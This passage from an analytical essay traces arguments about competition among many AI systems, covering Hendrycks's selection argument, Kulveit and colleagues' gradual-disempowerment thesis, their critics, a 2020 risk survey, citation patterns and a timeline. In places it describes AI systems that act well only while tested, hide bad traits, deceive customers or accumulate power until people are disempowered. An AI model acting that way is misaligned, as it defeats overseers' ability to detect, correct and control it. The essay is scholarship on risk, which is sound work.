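Training and testing can't remove every bad trait. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests, and an AI could likewise behave well until a test was over. Hendrycks therefore also wants tools for examining what happens inside a model and an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. Even an AI that reported its beliefs honestly could mislead people if it had deceived itself. As an example of self-deception, he mentions that 94% of academics in one survey placed themselves in the top half of their field.

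For a world with many AIs, he proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people strong enough to restrain any AI that tries to dominate the others. He compares it to groups of early humans joining forces against would-be tyrants. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than the rest combined, or if its AI members turned against people. A successful worldwide Leviathan would also be a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, even though its members would share power.

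Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and to avoid giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs survive. Above all, he urges companies and countries to cooperate until the competitive pressure that causes the problem disappears, but this requires the same global coordination that Bostrom called for in 2004.

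### The appendix table

In his appendix, Hendrycks contrasts his "evolutionary" view with earlier accounts of AI risk in a twelve-row table. As he describes the earlier view, unreliable training causes misalignment, and the only AI that matters is inside the leading laboratory's server room and intends to disempower humanity. On that view, any misalignment leads to doom, so researchers need an airtight solution, but aligning the AI with one person would be enough.

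On the evolutionary view, many AIs act in the world at once and resemble living things, perhaps an invasive species. They may behave selfishly without intending to, and evolutionary forces gradually weaken humanity's position. Some misalignment is inevitable because these forces never stop. The risks therefore include conflict among AIs, malicious agents and the combined effects of many systems, and people should reduce them with both social and technical measures.

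Earlier writers used the term "instrumental convergence" for their prediction that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means, such as power. Hendrycks predicts "fitness convergence", in which AIs that can edit their own values come to care only about spreading, because any other value is a handicap. He also doubts that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would last long among rivals that were not.

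The table describes the single-takeover story much better than it describes earlier work on multipolar scenarios. Critch and Krueger had already argued that aligning one system with one person was not enough. Christiano had described a slow loss of control, and Bostrom had described growth-only agents displacing agents with other values, for much the same reason as in fitness convergence. The claim that selection makes some misalignment inevitable is more distinctive, but the point about developmental bias puts it in doubt.

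### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Their answer consists of six claims:

1. These systems broadly satisfy human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
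3. If AI replaces this labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

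The second claim is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If machines do the work, companies lose much of their reason to produce what ordinary people want. Automation can also happen faster when people expect it, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to replace soon.

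A state needs citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate them and not treat them too badly. Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from taxes on wages. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the state would lose $40 billion, or 40% of its revenue. After automation it collects $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from taxes on wages. The same strike would then cost it $5 billion, or 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which also depend less on their citizens. Human soldiers and police can also refuse orders, so a government that automates their work removes another limit on its power.

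They treat culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete to spread. In the past, an ideology that badly damaged its followers' community tended to disappear when that community failed. If AIs can also create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could survive without healthy human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can make models from other companies behave similarly. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this, so deliberate correction has worked fairly well in this case.

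Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if a healthy state repairs a failing economy, the repair can create a new weakness. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford necessities because machines can make more profitable use of land and energy.

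The move from relative to absolute disempowerment is the hardest to justify. Bostrom pointed out that even a small amount of capital could support a person well in a much larger economy if the law protected that capital. The argument about the state gives a reason to fear that governments might stop protecting the property of people they no longer need. But it doesn't show that they would, and some might keep protecting it out of habit or principle.

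The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* include measuring AI's share of GDP, taxing the revenue AI generates, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and improving democratic procedures. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

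### Competition without evolving AIs

Competition drives most of this scenario. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business, and a state that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues make a selection argument about organisations when they write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually give way to those who do not.

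The AI systems themselves don't have to evolve. If every company and government rented the same AI model, and its developer never changed it, wages would still fall, and states would still collect more of their revenue from machines and need their citizens less. But there would be no variation among AIs, which Hendrycks's argument depends on.

Much of the story would hold even if all organisations grew at the same rate. Each firm would still replace workers to save money, and a world government without rivals might still automate its police for convenience. Selection makes the process harder to stop, because a country that holds back becomes less important. The cultural argument depends on selection more directly, but the variants competing there are ideas, and the hosts that spread them include AIs.

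### Comparison with the earlier arguments

| Argument | What competes | What carries over | Must individual AIs be misaligned? | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Digital minds and software modules | Design and values, through copying | No | Wages, enjoyment and perhaps consciousness |
| Hanson | Families of copied human minds | The original person's skills and attitudes | No | Their jobs and many present values, though he did not call this a catastrophe |
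| Christiano | Policies in training, and later systems in use | A policy's parameters | Yes, for the final takeover | Control over society |
| Critch and Krueger, with Critch's stories | Companies, countries and ways of producing goods | Business practices and rules | Not in principle, though some AIs in the stories are | Their lives |
| Hendrycks | AI agents, and the organisations that use them | Code, data, designs and imitated behaviour | Not at first, but selection produces it | Control, and perhaps their lives |
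| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, states and ideas | Business practices, institutions and culture | No | Influence over the economy, culture and the state, and perhaps their lives |

The idea that competition can produce a future nobody wants predates both later works. Hendrycks added an argument that AI systems will undergo natural selection because they meet each of its conditions. He also examined whether the biological causes of altruism would protect people. His account of agents that hide their bad traits is close to Christiano's, but it applies to a population of AIs in use.

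Kulveit and colleagues owe more to earlier writing about companies. Alexander had imagined an economy that trades without people, and Critch and Krueger had treated economic displacement as a route to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues' main addition is to extend this reasoning to the state and culture, and to argue that trying to repair one system can weaken another.

### Breeding AIs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that these are only minimum requirements. They use later work by Godfrey-Smith to distinguish clear cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. In a clear case, small variations arise without foresight and individuals inherit their traits from only a few parents. AI engineers, however, often make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from many rivals. Most importantly,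 they can partly predict what a change will do and decide whether to keep it.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can select for docility and obedience, so the animals that reproduce most may be the gentlest. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

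Hendrycks had already answered part of this objection. He wrote that developers usually choose whatever keeps them competitive, even if they would ideally want something else. On this view, selection by developers under competition is a form of natural selection. He too cited Godfrey-Smith in support.

The comparison with domestication is most convincing for traits that owners dislike and can observe. Companies want AIs that obey them, so an openly disobedient agent will sell badly. But obedience to an owner protects everyone else much less. A domesticated guard dog may still bite strangers, and a company might willingly buy a sales agent that obeys its managers and deceives its customers. Breeders would also struggle to remove a tendency to bite that dogs showed only when nobody was watching.

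Borrowing between rivals is a weaker objection. It makes lines of descent hard to trace, but it can also spread a profitable trait faster, as when Microsoft adopted the technology behind Chrome. If the trait is harmful and nobody wants to give up the profit, the engineers' foresight may only speed up its spread.

### Would people let it happen?

Christiano's 2021 objection to Critch also applies to gradual disempowerment, since well-aligned AI advisers could warn their owners and help them reach an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues partly rely on this idea when they propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they argue that each AI could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from human welfare. A company's AI might faithfully cut costs and a government's might faithfully prevent unrest, and together they could leave citizens with less power. Delegates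 would help only if people without wealth or political influence could also get capable ones, and if institutions had a reason to listen to those delegates.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but neglect people's reactions that might slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new political movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters recently demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

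He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. The expectation of powerful AI might cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. People who feared disempowerment could then act in time to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the danger and resist. They argued that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that automated security forces might predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks they gave such conflict too little attention, which is a fair criticism because their scenario covers all of society. But he doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment,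 and that a failed uprising might strengthen those already in power.

Jedlička's historical examples support both sides. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect. Later workers could win concessions by striking because employers still needed them, but AI could remove that need. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when people may still be getting richer and have less reason to protest.

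Differences in national policy could also make the problem worse, because they supply the variation that selection needs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people, the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power.

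## What do surveys, citations and dates show about continuity?

By August 2020, people who worked on AI risk were giving more weight, on average, to disasters involving many AI systems than to a takeover by a single one. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed them that month and summarised the answers in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (June 2021). Attention had therefore begun to shift well before 2022, but mainly towards Christiano's two stories. The survey did not ask about competition among aligned systems.

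The citation evidence for continuity is mixed. Hendrycks cites almost none of the earlier writing on multipolar scenarios, while Kulveit and colleagues cite most of it, and one of them was an author of some of it.

### The survey of August 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, and 75 answered (56%). Most of the 135 worked at AI safety or governance organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

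The survey asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In Part I, AIs pursue whatever is easy to measure, and in Part II, several AIs seek influence and then fail catastrophically. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war between humans that AI makes worse. Respondents could also assign some probability to "other scenarios".

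These are conditional probabilities, so they look larger than the risks themselves. Scott Alexander's report on the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), puts the respondents' median estimate of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. A respondent with that estimate who gave a scenario 12% thought it had a 1.2% chance of happening.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, between 15% and 18% for each of the five and 25% for "other", because some people put most of their probability on one answer. The combined mean for Christiano's two scenarios was therefore 30% to 36%, about twice the mean for the single takeover.

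Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The typical distance of an answer from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, compared with about 28 if respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6.

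The best evidence of change is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single takeover since their first year in the field. That is about 52 people, if all 75 respondents answered the question. Even if none of the 60 people who didn't respond had lowered their estimates, those 52 would be 38% of the 135 people asked.

A lower estimate need not mean that respondents found the single takeover less plausible. Suppose a researcher once gave it a 6% chance and all other AI catastrophes together 4%, so that it made up 60% of the total. If she later read Christiano and raised the others to 8%, its share would fall to about 43%, even though she still gave it 6%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that respondents might expect other disasters to happen first.

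The 69% figure also depends on respondents' memories, and they entered the field in different years, so it does not date the change. According to Alexander, this survey was new in asking how AI might go wrong. Large surveys of AI experts in 2012–2014 and 2016–2017 had asked how likely a very bad outcome was, so they contain no earlier figures for the separate scenarios.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that almost all the scenarios other than the single takeover had become salient only in "the last four years or so", or since about 2017. The texts they cited for the alternatives fit this: one from 2016 on misuse, one from 2018 on war, and Christiano's post from 2019. But a scenario can become salient long after somebody first describes it, and Bostrom had written about competition among uploads in 2004. In their survey, they called the single takeover "Superintelligence", although Bostrom's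 book of that name describes many scenarios, and they later thought the label was probably a mistake.

### The option that was missing

None of the survey's five scenarios described AI systems that serve their owners faithfully but ruin the world by competing. Critch and Krueger had published ARCHES earlier in 2020, and Critch's production web appeared seven months after the survey. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions, so the omission is some evidence that harm from competition among aligned systems was still a minority concern in 2020.

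A respondent who feared such a failure would have had to split it among the available answers. The production web might partly fit Part I, since its companies pursue measurable output. Critch's flash war starts with a malfunction, so it would not fit the survey's "war", which required deliberate human action as the immediate cause. The rest would have gone under "other", the answer with the highest median. Some respondents explained what they meant by "other", and most of their scenarios had never appeared in a public write-up. The published summary does not describe those scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the 20% concerned competition.

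The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe also caused difficulty, because it covered any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would count if an aligned AI could have prevented it but nobody had built one. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases, and the researchers agreed that they should have made this clearer.

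The summary, published in June 2021, cited the recent "failure stories" by Critch and Christiano as a sign that exploring more scenarios was worthwhile, and said that readers seemed to have received them well. It also thanked Krueger, a co-author of ARCHES, for comments.

A 2022 survey provides similar evidence, but it is not properly comparable. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate the likelihood and impact of 47 conditions, such as a fast or a slow takeoff. They grouped these conditions into 14 dimensions, which can combine into more than 15 million possible futures. They report increased uncertainty about a scenario with one powerful agent, confidence that there will be many agents, and greater concern about influence-seeking.

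However, an expert who thinks a world with many agents is likely may still not expect competition among them to cause a disaster. The respondents and questions also differed from those of 2020, so a difference in the answers would not show that anyone had changed their mind. The paper is more useful as evidence that the idea of "structural" risk had reached intelligence researchers as well as AI safety specialists by 2022. Its three authors all worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States, and they took the category from Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

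### Two reference lists

Hendrycks lists 87 references in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. More than thirty concern evolution, in biology or elsewhere, ranging from Darwin to a study of infanticide among lions. He also cites Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), a classic book on how individual choices add up to results that nobody intended.

Hendrycks cites two works by Bostrom, *Superintelligence* for its example of an AI that makes paperclips, and a 2003 paper on what we lose by delaying technological progress. He does not cite Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution", which is much closer to his own argument. His reference list contains nothing by Hanson, Alexander, Christiano, Critch or Krueger.

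Hendrycks wrote the paper for a wide audience, so he had less reason than usual to review a specialised literature. But he also claimed that his work differed from "much of the prior research" because it considered fitness and multiple AI agents. A reader who relied on his references would not learn that others had already written at length about many competing AIs. The references suggest that he approached the subject mainly through evolutionary theory, though he may still have read or discussed the earlier work.

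Kulveit and colleagues list 70 references, including *The Age of Em*, Alexander's essay on the ascended economy, Christiano's 2019 post, ARCHES and Hendrycks's paper. They use some of these to support particular steps in their argument, which is stronger evidence of influence than a mention in a related-work section. They cite Hanson when they argue that AI labour can expand faster than human labour, Alexander when they suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and Christiano when they doubt that people could closely oversee so much automated work.

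Their references also include a version of Bostrom's worry from two years before "The Future of Human Evolution". His 2002 list of ways humanity's future could be ruined included one where "our core values are eroded by evolutionary development". He thought this might take a long time, but that choices made soon could determine whether it happened.

| Earlier work | Cited by Hendrycks | Cited by Kulveit and colleagues |
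|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's list of existential risks (2002) | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) | No | No |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Yes | Yes |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* (2016) | No | Yes |
| Alexander on the ascended economy (2016) | No | Yes |
| Christiano, "What failure looks like" (2019) | No | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk (2019) | No | No |
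| Critch and Krueger, ARCHES (2020) | No | Yes |
| Critch's stories of multipolar failure (2021) | No | No |

The last row understates the connection. Kulveit and colleagues quote a description of the production web from a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That paper sorts the large-scale risks of AI into types, one of which Kulveit and colleagues say matches the danger they have in mind. Critch's idea therefore reached them in print through his later paper, though they do not cite the post in which he first told the story.

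Their related work section covers 17 publications, nine from before 2022 and eight from 2023 or later, which gives a rough picture of how this literature grew. At least one appeared in every year from 2014 to 2021 except 2017. In 2015, for example, Dafoe argued that economic and military competition limits what societies can do on a large scale, even if people can ignore it for a while. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether AI could bring back Malthusian conditions, in which many people could not afford basic necessities.

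The section includes about one publication a year for 2014 to 2021 and nearly four a year from 2023 to January 2025. Part of this increase may arise because authors tend to know and cite recent work better than old work. The 17 publications also cover several kinds of gradual or competitive danger, and some make no selection argument. The absence of a long gap is therefore more informative than the size of the increase.

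### Shared authors and conversations

Krueger is the clearest personal link, since he co-wrote both ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment*. But the later paper had six authors, with Kulveit and Raymond Douglas as the two lead authors, so his co-authorship alone does not show where its main ideas came from.

Kulveit had taken part in the earlier debate, commenting on Christiano's post in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues also thank Shulman, who had discussed selection with Christiano, written about digital minds with Bostrom, and argued with Critch about whether alignment would be enough. The thanks show that they had talked to someone who knew the earlier arguments well, though not that Shulman agreed with them.

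Critch kept working on the subject after 2021. Besides his paper with Russell, he published an estimate in 2024 that Kulveit and colleagues quote. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, for example through pollution or war. In 2021 he had put the chance of a similar outcome this century at 10% or more. The earlier figure was a minimum, so he may not have become more pessimistic.

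Hendrycks has no such documented links. He is the only author of his 2023 article, and the eight people he thanks do not include Bostrom, Hanson, Christiano, Critch or Krueger. This is not enough to conclude that he worked in isolation, and a case from 2021 shows how easily a personal link could disappear from the record.

### Kumar's two explanations

That year Ramana Kumar, an AI researcher, wrote a short post called *Intelligence or Evolution?*. At the end he mentioned a conversation with Critch and the researcher Victoria Krakovna, and another with Dafoe, in which the question in his title had come up as a central disagreement. A few months earlier, Critch had thanked Kumar for comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Without these acknowledgements, a reader would know only that Kumar cited Critch, not that they had discussed the subject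 in person.

Kumar compared two very general explanations of why the future might turn out a certain way. Either somebody wanted that outcome, or selective forces favoured it. Since both can be true, he sharpened the contrast by asking whether anyone was trying to produce the outcome. He called the explanation "intelligence" if someone was, and "evolution" if nobody was.

He then sorted earlier writing by the explanation it supported. The evolution group included ARCHES, Critch's post, *The Age of Em*, Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" and a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how much of humanity's success comes from culture rather than individual cleverness. The intelligence group included Yudkowsky's case for the power of intelligence and Bostrom's hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form.

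Kumar's "evolution" is broader than a selection argument. It includes markets, game theory and traps in which everyone follows an incentive that leaves them all worse off. Alexander's polluting fish farms would count, although no farm has to outgrow another. Even so, the post shows that by the end of 2021 at least one researcher saw the work of Hanson, Alexander, and Critch and Krueger as a single line of thought.

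He did not decide between the two explanations. In favour of evolution, he noted that it explains much about which creatures and ideas are common today, and that the present world looks more like a competitive market than a single decision-maker. To show that this will continue, he thought, someone would have to argue that no AI will get far ahead of the rest, and explain why the long trend towards larger cooperating groups, from cells to bodies and from tribes to civilisations, should stop.

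A commenter replied that superintelligent systems would not evolve because they could copy their goals without error, and guessed that this might take 0.001% of their resources in extra storage. A system that protected its goals would then be at almost no disadvantage to one that did not. Someone answered in another comment that perfect copying does not keep goals stable when a system's way of reasoning changes. Perfect copying would also preserve existing differences, so if two developers gave their systems different goals, the faster-growing system could still displace the other without any mutation.

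Kumar's post attracted little notice, and one reader wondered why. But when Hendrycks posted a summary of his paper as *AI and Evolution* on 30 March 2023 (Dan H, 2023), a commenter linked to Kumar's post the same day. At least one reader therefore connected the two, although Hendrycks's references do not include Kumar's post.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Hanson describes an economy of copied minds |
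| 2002–2004 | Bostrom warns that evolution could erode human values |
| 2014 | Bostrom devotes a chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes; Alexander publishes "Meditations on Moloch" |
| 2016 | Hanson's *The Age of Em*; Alexander on the ascended economy |
| 2018 | Korinek and Stiglitz consider a return to Malthusian conditions |
| 2019 | Christiano's "What failure looks like"; Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk |
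| 2020 | ARCHES; the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
| March–April 2021 | Critch's stories and the debate about them |
| Late 2021 | Kumar's *Intelligence or Evolution?* |
| January 2022 | Clarke and Whittlestone clarify structural risk |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Hendrycks consults two web pages for his paper |
| March 2023 | Hendrycks publishes the paper |
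| 2023 | Critch and Russell's paper on types of large-scale risk |
| January 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment* |

The entry for December 2022 comes from Hendrycks's references. Two of them give the dates he viewed web pages, 12 and 13 December, less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. One page is about poor spelling in the "auto-correct generation". The other is a 2010 newspaper article about the American government promoting cheese while warning people about fat. Since he was already collecting such incidental examples, he had probably worked out his main argument by then, perhaps before ChatGPT existed.

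Dates of this kind prove only that a paper was under way by a certain day. The last access date in *Gradual Disempowerment* is 23 January 2025, and the paper appeared that month, so authors sometimes look up references shortly before publication. Hendrycks may still have begun in early December and written quickly.

The sequence of publications has no long gap after 2014. The clarification by Clarke and Whittlestone and the survey by Kilian and colleagues both appeared in the year between Kumar's post and Hendrycks's draft. But the table shows when people published, which is weak evidence of how many others paid attention.

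Scores on discussion sites seem to be an unreliable measure of attention here, because taken literally they would mean that interest collapsed in 2023. Critch's post on research areas from November 2020 has 204 points and 37 comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. His stories from March 2021 have 271 points and 64 comments. Hendrycks's 2023 summary has 41 points on the Effective Altruism Forum.

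Hendrycks was reaching a much larger audience outside the forums. Time magazine published his essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) on 31 May. He wrote that scientists have seen meaningful evolution in fruit flies within ten generations, and that AIs could adapt faster still. The forum scores also come from different sites and accumulate for years, so some of a 2021 post's points may come from people who read it after 2023. A score can reflect an author's reputation as much as interest in the topic.

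### Critch's forecast of neglect

In April 2021 Critch predicted that researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least the next three to five years. He said a major reason was that people like Christiano were sceptical of the kinds of technical work he recommended. The forecast would have been wrong if multi/multi delegation had become a major part of the field before April 2024, or before April 2026 on the five-year version.

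Hendrycks's paper and Critch's work with Russell both appeared in 2023, so the subject was not completely neglected. But in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues still wrote that discussions of AI risk focused largely on deliberate misuse and on sudden action by misaligned systems, and that these scenarios had motivated most of the technical and policy work. In 2026 Millidge called the study of worlds with many AIs fairly underexplored. Writers have a reason to call their own subject neglected, as Critch did, so these remarks are weaker evidence than a count of papers.

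The forecast also lacks a threshold for neglect. Suppose that 5 of 500 papers on AI risk dealt with the subject in one year, and 40 of 2,000 did so a few years later. The number of papers on the subject would have grown eightfold and their share would have doubled to 2%, but 98% of papers would still be about something else. Claims that the subject was growing rapidly and that it was neglected would both be correct.

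Critch was referring specifically to research on ways for many people to safely hand tasks to many AI systems. Hendrycks's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment* both propose remedies but consist mostly of arguments that a danger exists. Kulveit and colleagues say "fundamental research" is still likely to be necessary on what they call ecosystem alignment, keeping human values and control in a whole society of people and AI systems. If they were right, Critch's forecast held for this research for at least three years and nine months, while warnings about the danger became more common.
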